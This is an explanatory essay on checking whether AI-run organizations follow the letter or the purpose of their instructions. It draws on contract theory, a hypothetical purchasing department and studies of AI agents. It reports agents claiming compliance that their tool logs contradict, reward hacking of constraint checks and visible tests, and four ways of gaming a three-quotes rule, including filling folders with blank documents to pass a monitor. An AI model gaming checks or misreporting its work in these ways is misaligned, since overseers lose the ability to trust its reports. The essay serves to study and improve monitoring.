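# Checking whether AI-run organizations follow the letter or the purpose of their instructions

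## The letter and the purpose of an instruction as two tests of compliance

Literal compliance and purposive compliance are two tests of whether an organization has followed its instructions. An organization complies literally when it does what the words of an instruction require, and purposively when it does what serves the aim for which someone gave the instruction. Usually the same act passes both tests. The tests give different results when an organization follows the words but defeats the aim, or when it breaks the words because following them would have defeated the aim.

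Lawyers know this distinction as the letter and the spirit of the law. *Learning from Learning Machines* (2020), a paper on optimisation and social norms, defines the letter as the expectations that the parties have written down, while the spirit includes those they hold tacitly. People turn to the letter first because a reviewer can read it, but has to work out the spirit from what the parties said, did and took for granted. A person checking an organization has to find out which of the two it has been following. Which of them a court should enforce is a separate dispute with a large literature.

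### Principals, AI-run organizations and drift

The principal is the person or body whose instructions an organization has to carry out, such as the owners of a firm or the minister in charge of an agency. An AI-run organization is a firm, agency or military unit in which AI agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) make most of the decisions. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, use a narrower technical definition, under which several language-model agents hold different roles, communicate with one another and work towards a common goal. They found that teams of agents met business goals better than the same model working alone but followed the developer's behaviour guidelines less well, which gives principals a reason to check the organization as well as the models inside it.

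Principals can usually tolerate a single lapse. Drift, a lasting movement of an organization's conduct away from what its principals direct, is more serious. A drift monitor is a person, office or system that measures drift and reports it to the principals. The monitor applies the same test to many acts and compares one period with the next. A test that makes the same mistakes at the same rate every year can still reveal a trend, but if the organization's own behaviour changes the rate of mistakes, the trend may not be real.

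### Rules and standards

Legal theorists also distinguish between two forms an instruction can take, rules and standards. *The Politics of Legalism* (Braithwaite and Braithwaite, 1995), a study of nursing-home inspection, defines a rule as a norm of the form "in circumstance X, do Y or not-Y". A standard tells people to achieve a value, goal or outcome and leaves the choice of actions to them. *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (Korobkin, 2000) gives a speed limit of 65 miles per hour as an example of a rule, because a driver's speed alone determines whether they have broken it. "Drive at a speed that suits the conditions" would be a standard.

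Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, distinguishes a rule, whose content is decided before anyone acts, from a standard, whose content is decided afterwards. Whoever writes a speed limit has already decided which speeds are too fast. If the law instead requires "a speed that suits the conditions", a judge decides afterwards whether a driver was going too fast for, say, a particular wet road. The distinction doesn't depend on how detailed the law is, so a rule with forty exceptions is still a rule if someone wrote them all down in advance.

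Kaplow argues that, because of this timing, rules typically cost more to create, while standards cost more to interpret, both for the person deciding how to act and for the adjudicator looking back. Suppose that drafting a rule costs a principal *F* more than drafting a standard, and that judging each act against the standard costs *v* more than judging it against the rule. The rule is then cheaper once the organization has performed more than *F/v* acts. If the extra drafting costs $20,000 and each judgement costs an extra $50, the break-even point is 400 acts, which a busy organization might pass in a week. On cost alone, principals with a lot of conduct to check should prefer rules.

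Kaplow also discusses how rules can be overinclusive, catching acts that do no harm, and underinclusive, missing acts that do. Both faults come from fixing a rule's content before anyone knows the facts of the case.

Literal and purposive compliance are two ways of testing conduct against an instruction, and they don't correspond to rules and standards, which are two kinds of instruction. A reviewer can apply either test to a rule. With a standard, the two tests nearly merge because the standard's words state its aim. For example, nobody can check whether a department "bought at a fair price" without first judging what was fair. The choice between the tests therefore arises mostly when principals have issued rules.

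Real instructions also mix rules and standards. Braithwaite and Braithwaite warn that the divide between the two is not neat, "the world being full of rules about standards and standards about rules". They add that the rule on paper may not be the rule in force. For example, where the posted limit is 60, police may ignore speeds up to about 65 unless the driver is rude to them. Korobkin's example of a driver leaves out this complication. Any claim that rules are easy to check should take into account how the checkers apply them.

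### A purchasing department and four purchases

Suppose AI agents run a purchasing department. Its principals have given it one rule, to obtain three written quotes for any purchase above $10,000. They want it to pay a fair price and favour no supplier. Governments are already bringing AI into this kind of work. In a speech published by Albania's Media and Information Agency, *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a new system of centralized public purchasing in which an AI system called Diella is to support every step, from technical specifications to the evaluation of bids. The agency says the change shifts the focus from procedures to results and that humans will still make the decisions, so this is not yet an AI-run organization.

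The department's purchases can turn out in four ways.

In the first case, the department follows both the letter and the purpose of the instruction. It needs office chairs, gets written quotes of $14,000, $14,900 and $16,200 from three unconnected suppliers, and buys from the cheapest.

In the second, it keeps to the words of the instruction but defeats its aim, which is called gaming. It buys a batch of laptops through two $6,000 orders with a supplier it favours, when a rival would have charged $10,500 for the batch. Neither order exceeds $10,000, so neither needs quotes, at least if "purchase" means a single order. The principals have overpaid by $1,500, and the favoured supplier has faced no competition. Splitting an order is only one way of gaming an instruction.

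In the third case, the department breaks the words of the instruction but serves its aim. A pump fails and a basement starts to flood. Only one supplier has the right pump in stock, and the department buys it at once for $18,000 without getting three quotes. That supplier charges everyone the same price, and other suppliers list similar pumps at similar prices but need weeks to deliver. The purchase is still a departure, because any act that breaks the words of an instruction is one, whether or not it serves the aim.

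In the fourth case, it violates both the letter and the purpose of the instruction, which also counts as a departure. It gives a $30,000 cleaning contract to the favoured supplier without asking any other supplier, at a third above the going rate.

| | Aim served | Aim defeated |
|---|---|---|
| **Words kept** | Chairs: three quotes, cheapest chosen | Laptops: two $6,000 orders to a favoured supplier |
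| **Words broken** | Pump: emergency purchase at a fair price | Cleaning contract: no quotes, inflated price |

Researchers have used the same grid to study how people apply rules. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2025), in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, describe a flat with a no-shoes rule meant to keep the floor clean. A visitor in brand new shoes breaks the text of the rule but keeps the floor clean, while a barefoot visitor with filthy feet follows the text but dirties the floor. *Blind Refusal* (2026), a study of how language models respond when users want help getting round rules, sorts cases where someone breaks only the letter of a rule into three kinds: the rule-makers did not consider the situation, they lacked information the person has, or they phrased the rule badly. The pump is mainly a case of the first kind, because whoever wrote the three-quotes rule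 was thinking of chairs.

### What each test gets wrong

A reviewer who checks only the words will pass the chairs and the laptops and fail the pump and the cleaning contract. If the principals want a fair price and no favouritism, the reviewer is right about the chairs and the cleaning contract but wrong about the laptops and the pump. In Kaplow's terms, the rule was underinclusive for the laptops and overinclusive for the pump.

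The literal check errs on two of the four kinds of purchase, but its error rate depends on how common each kind is. If nearly everything the department buys resembles the chairs, the check will nearly always be right. But the mix can change, which can mislead a drift monitor. Suppose the department makes 1,000 purchases a year. In the first year, 60 resemble the cleaning contract, 10 the laptops and 30 the pump, and the other 900 are in order. In the second year, the department learns to split its orders, so 5 purchases resemble the cleaning contract and 65 the laptops, while the rest stay the same. Failures on the literal check fall from 90 to 35, which looks like an improvement, but 70 purchases defeat the aim in each year.

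In general, the literal count of failures differs from the true count by the number of justified departures minus the number of gamed purchases. When those two numbers are equal, the total is correct, but the verdicts on those cases are still wrong. A run of burst pipes would raise the literal count even if the department served its principals as well as before.

Albania's official figures provide a real example. Rama told the audience that direct negotiations without prior publication had fallen from 31% of procurement procedures in 2012 to 2.4% in the latest year. That figure measures whether officials followed a competitive form, so a rigged tender that followed the form would count as an improvement. In September 2026, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation over an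 alleged scheme to rig tenders. The allegation is unproven and concerns the agency, so it is not evidence about the AI system's decisions. But if it proved true, the 2.4% figure would not have revealed the rigging.

The obvious remedy is a purpose review, in which a person or model judges whether an act served the instruction's aim. The reviewer could judge all four purchases correctly if two conditions hold.

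One problem is that the reviewer has to know the aim. A reviewer who thought the principals wanted only low prices would accept a favoured supplier who happened to be cheap, while one who thought they also wanted a paper trail for the auditors would mark down the pump purchase. The example avoids this problem by stating the aim in a sentence, but real principals often have several aims and may never have ranked them.

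The other condition is that the reviewer knows the facts, which the files only partly supply. In the files, the pump and the cleaning contract are both large orders with no quotes attached, and the two laptop orders look like any other pair of small orders. To tell these cases apart, the reviewer needs to know whether the basement really flooded, who had pumps in stock that day, whether the two laptop orders met a single need, and what competing suppliers were charging. The department under review holds much of this information. Without it, a reviewer judging by purpose is guessing, and could do worse than one who only counts quotes.

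A literal check is wrong to flag the pump only because these principals put the aim first, and others might not. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published description of how its models should behave, tells a model to consider both the literal wording of instructions and the intent behind them. But once the model and user have agreed on a scope of action, the model must stay within it, even when stepping outside seems to be in the user's best interest. It should instead notify the user and ask for approval. Under such an instruction, an agent facing the flood would have to contact its principals before buying a pump, and a literal check would be right to flag an unapproved purchase. Principals who want their wording followed this strictly should tell the monitor.

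### The trade-off as a claim to test

On the usual view, a monitor choosing between the two tests must give up some validity to get reliability, or the other way round. Reliability is how far independent reviewers of the same conduct reach the same verdict, and validity is how far a verdict matches the truth about that conduct. Braithwaite and Braithwaite give the example of a 12-inch ruler that is really 13 inches long, so its measurements are consistent but wrong. A literal check, on this view, resembles that ruler. It takes little effort and gives repeatable results, but they are off by an amount that nobody has measured. A purpose review tries to measure the right thing, but reviewers may interpret an instruction's purpose differently, and the organization can defend its departures from the letter as faithful to that purpose.

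AI developers make a similar case when they explain how they guide their models. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that clear rules make violations easier to identify and don't rely on the good sense of whoever follows them. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that one reason for explicit policies is that they reduce variation across similar cases, but concedes that not everything that matters about a model's behaviour can be reduced to explicit rules. Both companies have long experience of writing instructions for AI, but they are giving reasons for a design choice, and neither document measures how often two reviewers agree.

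Where researchers have measured agreement between inspectors, the results do not support the usual view that precise rules are checked more consistently. Braithwaite and Braithwaite expected Australia's broad, subjective nursing-home standards to produce erratic ratings, but found that inspectors applied them more consistently than American inspectors applied much more detailed requirements. This evidence comes from one field in two countries and cannot settle the question for AI-run organizations, but it shows that precise wording does not guarantee consistent checking.

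A literal check may also stop being literal when someone with judgement carries it out. Nunes and colleagues gave 115 people and four language models short cases about dogs in restaurants, vehicles in parks, shoes indoors and the shooting of wild animals, and asked how far they agreed that the person in each case "broke the rule". The question did not mention purpose, but both the rule's text and its purpose affected the answers of people and models. Both groups also gave the text somewhat less weight in newly written cases than in ones already published. A program that counts quotes would ignore purpose, but a person or a language model asked whether the department broke the three-quotes rule may well be lenient about the pump. The monitor would then be recording a mix of the two tests as the result of the literal one.

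## What makes an instruction checkable

Whether an outsider can check that an instruction was followed depends on what records exist, as well as on how precisely the instruction is worded. Quotes are easy to count because they are saved in a file, but some equally precise instructions leave no records, and some vague ones leave many.

### What the parties can see and what they can prove

Economists who study contracts distinguish between observable and verifiable facts. A fact is observable if the parties to a deal can see it, and verifiable if they can also prove it to a third party, such as a judge. *Contracts as Reference Points* (Hart and Moore, 2008) illustrates the difference with a wedding. A judge can find out whether the caterer provided food, but not how good the cake was or whether the host was friendly to the catering staff. The guests know whether the cake was dry because they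 tasted it, but they would find that hard to prove to a court a year later.

Hart and Moore call performance within the letter of a contract "perfunctory" and performance within its spirit "consummate", terms they take from the economist Oliver Williamson. In their model, a court can enforce only perfunctory performance. The two kinds of performance resemble literal and purposive compliance, except that consummate performance includes meeting the letter of the contract. A caterer who bakes a good cake, for example, has also delivered the food. The model therefore doesn't cover the emergency pump case, where the department broke the letter to serve the aim.

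In the model, each party feels entitled to the best outcome the contract allows. A party that gets less "shades", meaning that it keeps to the letter of the contract but withholds the extra part that the spirit calls for. Suppose a buyer values a widget at 100 and the seller can make it for nothing. If they leave the price open until neither can find another partner, the buyer feels entitled to pay 0 and the seller to receive 100. At any price *p*, the buyer is aggrieved by *p* and the seller by 100 − *p*, for a total of 100. If each unit of grievance leads to *θ* units of damage, with *θ* between 0 and 1, shading destroys 100*θ* of the 100 that the trade could have produced. If *θ* is 0.2, the loss is 20 at any price.

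Fixing the price early, while rival sellers are still competing, leaves the parties nothing to quarrel about and removes the loss. But a fixed price can block a worthwhile trade when values or costs change. Hart and Moore conclude that parties will tend to specify the matters on which their interests clash most, such as price, and leave the rest more flexible.

Hart and Moore assume that nobody can prove consummate performance in court, that it costs a party about as much as perfunctory performance, and that the contract fixes what each side feels entitled to. They call their behavioural assumptions strong and say that no single model or experiment supports precisely what they do. Their model works out what follows if the spirit of a contract is unverifiable, but doesn't show that it is. It also gives no reason to think that AI agents hold grudges. A drift monitor can use the distinction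 between observable and verifiable facts without relying on the psychological assumptions.

The word "never" is also too strong outside the model. Someone who expected a dispute could have kept a slice of the cake or asked ten guests about it that evening. Proof depends partly on what evidence someone arranged to collect. Hart and Moore allow for differences of degree. They describe rain at the wedding as close to verifiable, while a party's own costs and benefits leave more room for argument.

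Hart and Moore assume that both parties see everything that matters, but principals who hand purchasing to AI agents do not see the basement flood. They learn about it from the department or from whatever records exist. The monitor is in the judge's position, because it was not there either and has to report something the principals can rely on.

### Four conditions for a check

An outsider can check whether an instruction was followed when the act leaves a trace, someone set the criterion in advance, the party being checked does not solely control the record, and the principals have the resources to do the check. The purchasing department's rule requiring three written quotes for any purchase above $10,000 meets these conditions less fully than it seems to.

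Following the rule leaves a record because the quotes must be written. If the rule asked only for three quotes, the department could collect them by telephone and a reviewer would find no record of them. Even written quotes record only the end of the process, so a reviewer can't tell from them whether the department showed its favoured supplier the rival bids before that supplier named a price.

The rule specifies the number three and the $10,000 figure but doesn't define "purchase". The split laptop order passes if a purchase is a single order and fails if it is everything bought to meet one need, so two reviewers who consider only the wording could reach opposite verdicts. The principals could prevent this by counting all orders to the same supplier within 30 days as one purchase. Otherwise, the reviewer has to decide what the word means afterwards, as with a standard.

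*Offscript* (Clark, Bai and Mitra, 2025) describes a language model built to audit whether chatbots follow their users' standing instructions. The auditor was tested on 65 instructions that people had posted on Reddit. It held conversations with a chatbot and flagged those in which the chatbot seemed to break the instruction. It flagged at least one conversation for 84.6% of the instructions. Two expert reviewers then read the flagged conversations, and both confirmed a violation in only 22.2% of them. The reviewers agreed only modestly, with a kappa of 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

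Some of the disputed cases show what was missing from the instructions. One user had asked for concise answers, and when the auditor later requested three paragraphs, the chatbot wrote them. Whether that broke the instruction depends on whether a standing preference outranks a later request, which the user had never specified. Another user wanted Australian spelling, and the auditor got the chatbot to break the rule by asking it to reproduce American spellings exactly. "Use Australian spelling" is about as literal as an instruction can be, but it doesn't cover quoted text.

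The purchasing rule is weakest on control of the record, because the department both collects the quotes and files them. An agent that can write to the file can also fabricate the three quotes, and a reviewer who counts them would confirm only that the department can produce documents. The monitor could ask suppliers to send copies directly to an address the department cannot access, or compare the file with the bank's record of payments.

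Better evidence takes more work to collect. Counting files with a program takes almost no effort. But suppose 200 of the department's 1,000 yearly purchases exceed $10,000, and confirming a quote with the supplier takes ten minutes. Confirming three quotes for each of these purchases would take 100 hours a year, while doing so for a random sample of 20 would take 10. False alarms add to the work. In the study by Clark and colleagues, people had to read every flagged conversation, and neither reviewer saw a violation in just over half of them.

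### What agents say and what their logs show

An agent's own account of its work is the easiest record for a monitor to get. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tests how closely such accounts match what agents did. In its opening example, an auditor tells an AI assistant to open each file individually, without scripts. The assistant agrees, then processes all fifty files in one batch. The tool-call log shows the shortcut. The software that runs the agent, rather than the agent itself, writes this log each time the agent uses a tool.

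Shin defines the compliance gap as the share of sessions in which an agent says it follows the procedure, minus the share in which the log shows it did. The main experiment gave six models a set of 50 files, phrased the request in four ways, and tested each phrasing ten times per model, for 240 sessions. Under the default phrasing, no model complied in any of its ten sessions. Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the procedure in all ten sessions but followed it in none, a gap of 100 percentage points.

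Shin paraphrases the default request as "check these files", which is a weak way to demand a particular method. When the request explicitly forbade batch reading, four of the six models complied 90% to 100% of the time, but Llama 3.3 70B complied only 10% of the time and GPT-4o still never did. Much of the gap therefore depended on how firmly the user stated the procedure. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so these rates are a poor guide to how current models behave.

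A monitor's choice of evidence matters, because compliance was easier to detect in tool-call logs than in text output. Nine people without special training read the text output of 29 sessions, 15 of which had complied with the instruction. The majority recognised none of those 15 as compliant. Language models that read the same text classified between 40% and 53% of the sessions correctly on average, and 60% at best. Calling every session compliant would have been right 52% of the time. A program that scored the tool-call logs was right at least 95% of the time.

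Shin also offers a proof that no human or machine can detect the gap from text alone. The proof assumes that whatever the text fails to predict about the agent's conduct is statistically independent of the text, which is close to assuming the conclusion. In practice, an agent that skips a file may reveal the omission by describing the contents wrongly. The experiment is better evidence than the theorem, but it supports only the narrower claim that readers of the log did well on a task that readers of the text did badly.

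In the purchasing department, a note saying "three quotes obtained" is the agent's account, and the mail server's record of messages from suppliers is the log. A monitor should be especially wary of good explanations. In Shin's experiments, models recorded a reason for each decision in 97% of the sessions where they were asked to, but masked personal data before analysing it, as instructed, in only 4%. The masking task offered no batch tool, so the models were not simply taking a shortcut. A department with the same habits would record a reason for every purchase, including those where it had skipped the procedure.

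Logs are independent only while the agents cannot edit them or switch them off, and they record what an agent did but not why it did it.

### Precise instructions that nobody can check

The most detailed evidence on how many instructions meet these conditions comes from software. Programmers who use coding agents often give their project a context file, which tells the agents in plain text how to work there. For *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026), Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues collected 621 versions of such files and tried to check every instruction in them against the changes that agents later made. Of the 14,902 candidate instructions they extracted, only 2,053 (13.8%) ended in an observed result.

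| Stage | Instructions left | Why the others dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 14,902 | |
| Stated explicitly | 10,324 | The file only implied them or stated them unclearly |
| Ask for a concrete action | 8,726 | They named nothing definite for an agent to do |
| Leave a trace in the project | 6,552 | Nobody could tell from the files whether the agent complied |
| Have a checking program | 4,123 | No program passed the tests and won agreement from a second one |
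| Checked against real work | 2,053 | No agent changed a relevant kind of file |

A literal instruction can't always be checked, because following it may leave no trace. Voria and colleagues give the example of "run the linter" (a linter is a program that scans code for errors and style problems). The instruction is clear and easy for an agent to carry out, but the finished files don't show whether it did. Instructions about building and running software made up 8.8% of the explicit, concrete instructions, but 2.9% of those that left a trace.

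The 13.8% figure needs adjusting before it can be read as the share of instructions that can be checked. The last 2,070 instructions lost in the table had a checking program and were dropped only because the data contained no relevant piece of work. Counting them raises the share to about 28%. But a language model wrote the checking programs, and when one of the researchers inspected 94 of them, only 67 tested what the instruction asked for. If that rate holds throughout, about one instruction in five had a sound check. The true figure may be lower still, because the researchers also found that their software had counted too many instructions as leaving a trace.

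Voria and colleagues obtained checking programs for 62.9% of the traceable instructions overall. The rate was higher for instructions about architecture (72.5%) and testing (67.5%), and lower for those about security (48.5%). The failures were therefore not limited to instructions about the substance of engineering, although the researchers had worried that automatic checks would fail there and work for superficial conventions.

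Agents followed 54.4% of the checkable instructions every time and 37.3% never, with few in between. The researchers infer that checking a handful of rules gives little assurance about the rest. But the split may be less sharp than it looks. Half the instructions applied to three or fewer changes, which makes all-or-nothing results likely, although the pattern held among instructions that applied to at least five. Faulty checking programs may also have contributed. A common fault was to treat an example in the file as a strict requirement, which could make an instruction seem never followed. Most of the programs also reported compliance when they found nothing relevant to check, so an instruction could seem always followed if an irrelevant change was checked by mistake. A monitor that automates a literal check should first test it on cases where the right answer is known.

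The purchasing department could have rules with the same weakness. "Telephone three suppliers before ordering" is as precise as the three-quotes rule but may leave no usable evidence. Although "Pay a fair price" is vague, a monitor can compare the bank's record of what the department paid with what other suppliers say they were charging, and could establish that the department overpaid for the laptops. People might disagree about exactly which prices are fair, but some prices would be hard to defend. Some aims are therefore easier to check, at least roughly, than the procedures meant to serve them.

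### A career coach that followed some of its rules

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (Nepal, Soh and colleagues, 2027) compared a deployed agent's conduct with its written instructions, including instructions about manner that automatic tests usually leave out. The agent ran on GPT-4o and helped young adults reflect on their careers. It had been part of a randomized trial in which some participants talked to it over four days while others answered nearly the same questions in a written survey. In the larger of the trial's two studies, those who talked to the agent ended slightly less committed to their career plans and slightly more doubtful about them.

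The researchers coded all 17,930 conversation turns, from 185 participants in 687 sessions. Two people first coded a sample of 100 agent turns and 100 participant turns. The researchers then tested language models against the human codes and used the best of them to label the rest.

The two studies gave the same model different prompts. The first prompt, used with students, cast the agent as a facilitator that should ask one question at a time, collect at least fifteen responses per session and not overdo positive feedback. The second, used with a national sample, cast it as a conversation partner that should keep replies to one or two sentences, not be "overly agreeable" and ask "gently challenging" follow-up questions.

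Under the second prompt, 72% of replies stayed within the length cap and 98% of sessions ended with the scripted steps. But the agent praised or reassured the participant in 51.7% of its turns and challenged them in 1.2%. More than half of the participants never received a challenge. The praise figure includes brief openers such as "Great", but the agent gave more substantial praise in roughly a third of its turns. It praised people about half the time, whether they were exploring options, describing a barrier or typing a minimal answer.

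The two coders agreed only weakly about what counted as a challenge (kappa 0.34). Kappa is often low for rare events, and a version that corrects for rarity gives 0.86, which means the coders disagreed on about 7 turns in 100. Because that is several times the measured challenge rate of 1.2%, a looser definition could multiply the rate, but challenges would still be rare. The rate was 1.1% under the first prompt, which never asked the agent to challenge anyone, so adding the instruction seems to have changed almost nothing.

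Nepal and colleagues say that the agent followed only rules that could be checked and none about how to behave. However, the agent often broke checkable rules too. Only 7% of sessions in the first study reached the required fifteen responses, and the agent asked several questions at once in 39% of its turns despite the instruction to ask one. Instructions about manner may also have had some effect, because praise fell from 84% of turns under the first prompt to 52% under the more firmly worded second one. The participants changed along with the prompt, so the wording may not explain the whole difference. These results all come from one model in 2025.

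The four conditions explain the contrast better than a division between checkable and uncheckable rules. The trial's platform recorded every message, and the agent did not control that record, so praise was as well documented as length. But the prompt gave no criterion for how much agreement was "overly" agreeable. The researchers later defined praise and challenge, trained coders to apply the definitions, and validated language models to do the rest of the coding. Counting sentences requires none of this. The instructions about manner could be checked with that extra work, but nobody had done it before this study.

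### Writing only rules that can be verified

Nepal and colleagues advise prompt writers to use rules they can verify from transcripts, and then to verify them. Instead of telling a model not to be overly agreeable, they suggest allowing at most one affirming clause per turn and no praise in a turn that asks for a decision. Instead of asking for gentle challenge, they suggest having a second model produce one counterpoint per session and logging each one delivered.

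The main benefit of making rules checkable is that someone will notice when one fails. The researchers do not promise that agents will obey the rewritten rules more often. But checkable rules produce numbers that a drift monitor can compare from one period to the next. For example, 82% of replies kept to the length cap early in a session, but only 62% did after the fifteenth turn. Detecting a similar decline for "be concise" would require first deciding what "concise" meant.

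The rewritten rules leave out part of the original aim. An agent could comply perfectly by putting one affirming clause in every turn, but it would then praise people about twice as often as the agent in the trial did. A second model could comply by delivering one trivial counterpoint per session. The prompt's writers wanted praise to depend on what the participant had said, and a limit on each turn cannot require that. The researchers could detect the problem only by comparing how often praise followed different kinds of answer across thousands of turns. Some aims may be checkable only across a large number of acts. For example, a year of orders might prove that a purchasing department favours a supplier, which a single order rarely does.

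Checking that an agent followed a rule doesn't show that the rule was a good one. Only one of the behaviours the researchers tested was reliably linked to a worse outcome. Participants whom the agent asked more often to make a decision ended with more doubt about their plans, and the script told the agent to get a decision at each stage. This correlation doesn't show that the requests caused the doubt. The agent usually asked again when someone declined to choose, so indecisive people may have prompted more requests. But if the requests did cause harm, an agent with a perfect compliance score would have caused it too.

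If the purchasing department's principals followed the advice strictly, they would keep the three-quotes rule and delete the sentence about paying a fair price and favouring no supplier, which is the only standard by which the laptop purchase was wrong. Even in an emergency such as a flooded basement, the department's only guidance would be to collect three quotes. Voria and colleagues also recommend instructions whose results show up in an agent's work, but they still think plain-language instructions are needed to convey intent, with independent checks alongside.

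The advice is therefore more useful for deciding what to add to an instruction than what to leave out. Principals can state the aim, attach the checkable rules that usually serve it, and say which the department should follow when the two conflict. If its assumptions hold, Hart and Moore's model suggests that principals should focus their drafting effort on matters where their interests and the organization's are furthest apart. For a department that might favour a supplier, defining "purchase" so that the department cannot split an order is more useful than specifying the format of a quote.

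## How an organization can keep the letter and defeat the purpose

Besides splitting orders, the purchasing department could get around the three-quotes rule by collecting quotes as a sham, relabelling a purchase so that the rule no longer covers it, or satisfying the monitor's check without following the rule. Each method leaves different evidence, so a monitor that looks for one can easily miss the others.

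### Four ways to game the three-quotes rule

Splitting works against any rule with a threshold. The department can buy $30,000 of cleaning in three orders of exactly $10,000 and never ask for a quote. No single order looks wrong. If a reviewer checks a random 20 of 1,000 orders, the chance of drawing both orders in a given pair is about 1 in 2,600. It works better to sort all the orders by supplier and date, or to look at their sizes, because a cluster of orders at or just below $10,000 needs an explanation.

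In a sham, the department carries out the required step but makes sure it changes nothing. It might get a quote from its favoured supplier and approach two others that it knows are far more expensive. The file holds three genuine written quotes, and the favoured supplier wins. Forging the two losing quotes would be a departure, since a forgery isn't a quote. One such file is weak evidence, because honest buyers also approach expensive suppliers. But if the same two firms lose to the same winner in forty files, the competition is probably a sham.

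The department can relabel a transaction so that the rule no longer covers it. If the rule covers purchases, the department leases the laptops for three years, or adds the cleaning to an existing contract as an amendment. The supplier delivers much the same thing at a similar price. A reviewer who samples from the department's list of purchases won't find the lease, although the bank's records still show the payments.

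The department can also satisfy the check instead of the rule. If the monitor's program counts the files in each purchase folder, three blank documents will pass. This breaks the letter of the rule and meets only the program's criterion, but a monitor who reads only the program's output can't tell this from compliance. AI researchers call this reward hacking, which Efroni (2026), in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. People do it too. The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, mention a ninth-grade teacher in South Carolina who gave students the answers to a statewide test to improve her own performance rating.

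AI agents may keep the letter of their instructions and defeat the purpose without being prompted to. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on about 20,000 agents built on six frontier models. When the agents learned that any work passing the visible tests would count as accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before they had seen any teammate's work.

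A better literal check would catch the blank documents, but even a perfect one would pass the split order, the sham quotes and the lease, because in those cases the department did everything the wording required.

### Why effort moves to the measurable part of a job

An organization can defeat the purpose of a rule without planning to, by putting its effort where it earns credit. Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why so many employees receive a fixed wage even when their employer could measure some of their work. One of their examples is the dispute over paying teachers by their students' test scores, which critics feared would lead teachers to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication skills in favour of the basic skills on the test.

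In the model, an agent divides its effort between two tasks, and the principal can measure only one of them. The burden on the agent depends on its total effort, however it is divided, and the agent will willingly do a certain amount of work without a bonus. The principal pays a fixed wage plus a bonus for each unit of measured performance.

Suppose an agent in the purchasing department is content to work ten hours a week. It can spend *h* hours looking for fair prices, which nobody measures, and *q* hours assembling quote files, which the monitor counts. Its work is worth 100 × *h* × (*q* + 2) dollars a week to the principals, so the files are worth nothing unless the agent has looked for fair prices. On a fixed wage, the agent doesn't mind how it divides the ten hours, so it does what the principals ask. The best division for them is six hours on prices and four on files, which is worth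 $3,600 a week.

The principals now offer a bonus of $20 for each hour of work on quote files. An hour spent on prices earns no bonus, so the agent moves all its time to the files, as it would for a bonus of even one cent. It also works longer. If working *t* hours costs the agent the equivalent of 5(*t* − 10)² dollars, each further hour costs it about 10(*t* − 10) dollars, which reaches $20 at twelve hours. Measured work rises from four hours to twelve, while the value to the principals falls from $3,600 to zero.

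An agent will split its time between a measured task and an unmeasured one only if another hour pays equally well on both. An hour on the unmeasured task pays nothing extra, so the bonus on the measured task has to be zero too. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove that if the unmeasured task is essential, the best scheme of this kind is a fixed wage.

The shift is so complete because the model treats hours on the two tasks as perfect substitutes. In a more general version, the best bonus has the same sign as *B₁* − *B₂C₁₂*/*C₂₂*. Here *B₁* is the value to the principal of a little more measured work, *B₂* is the value of a little more unmeasured work, *C₁₂* is how much work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and *C₂₂* is how quickly the cost of the unmeasured task rises. When the tasks compete for the agent's time, *C₁₂* is positive and the best bonus is smaller, or even negative.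 When work on one task makes the other easier, *C₁₂* is negative and the best bonus is larger. For example, an agent that asks three suppliers for quotes also learns the market price, so rewarding it for quotes may improve the prices it gets. Such effects could be why simple procedural rules often work.

AI agents don't draw wages, but the same reasoning applies to anything that favours agents with high scores, such as a reward in training or the principals' choice of which agents to keep. A drift monitor that reports only a literal count can have this effect if the principals act on the count. One remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom derive is to put the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another. The principals could have one agent collect quotes and score it on them, while a second judges prices and has no paperwork to be scored on.

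### Rewarding a model for constraints alone

Training experiments with language models show a similar shift. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) divide an instruction into a request, which states the task, and constraints, which set conditions on the answer. "Explain why the sky is blue" would be a request, and "include exactly five numbers" a constraint. A program can count the numbers but can't judge the explanation. In one test, DeepSeek V4 Pro's answer to a request scored 9.33 out of 10 for quality. When the researchers added the five-number constraint, the model replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which got full marks from the program and 2.00 for quality.

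The researchers use Bayes' rule to show what a reward for constraints leaves out. If *x* is the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the answer, then

log *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*) = log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) + log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*c* | *x*).

The term log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*) is high when the answer meets the constraints, and log *p*(*y* | *x*) is high when the answer is a likely response to the request alone. The remaining term is the same for every answer, so it does not affect which answer is best. The usual training reward is the share of constraints that a program confirms are met, which is a proxy for log *p*(*c* | *x*, *y*). The reward includes no proxy for log *p*(*y* | *x*), so a model can get the maximum reward with an answer that has little to do with the request.

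Yoon and colleagues trained five configurations of small open models with this literal reward, and again with a corrected one. The averages were:

| | Constraint satisfaction (0–100) | Answer quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Literal reward | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| Corrected reward | 34.64 | 4.59 |

A monitor who tracked only constraint satisfaction would have chosen the models with the worst answers. Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points where the answer failed the constraint check before training and passed afterwards. It also fell by 1.26 points where the answer passed both times, so the damage was not limited to answers that the models had to change in order to pass.

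The correction took two attempts. Yoon and colleagues first tried rewarding the missing term directly, with a bonus for answers that the original model rated as likely responses to the request. The model they tested gamed that bonus too, by producing long, repetitive text, which is easy to predict and so rated as likely. Its average answer grew from 485 to 1,677 tokens (words or parts of words), and quality fell from 3.98 to 1.91.

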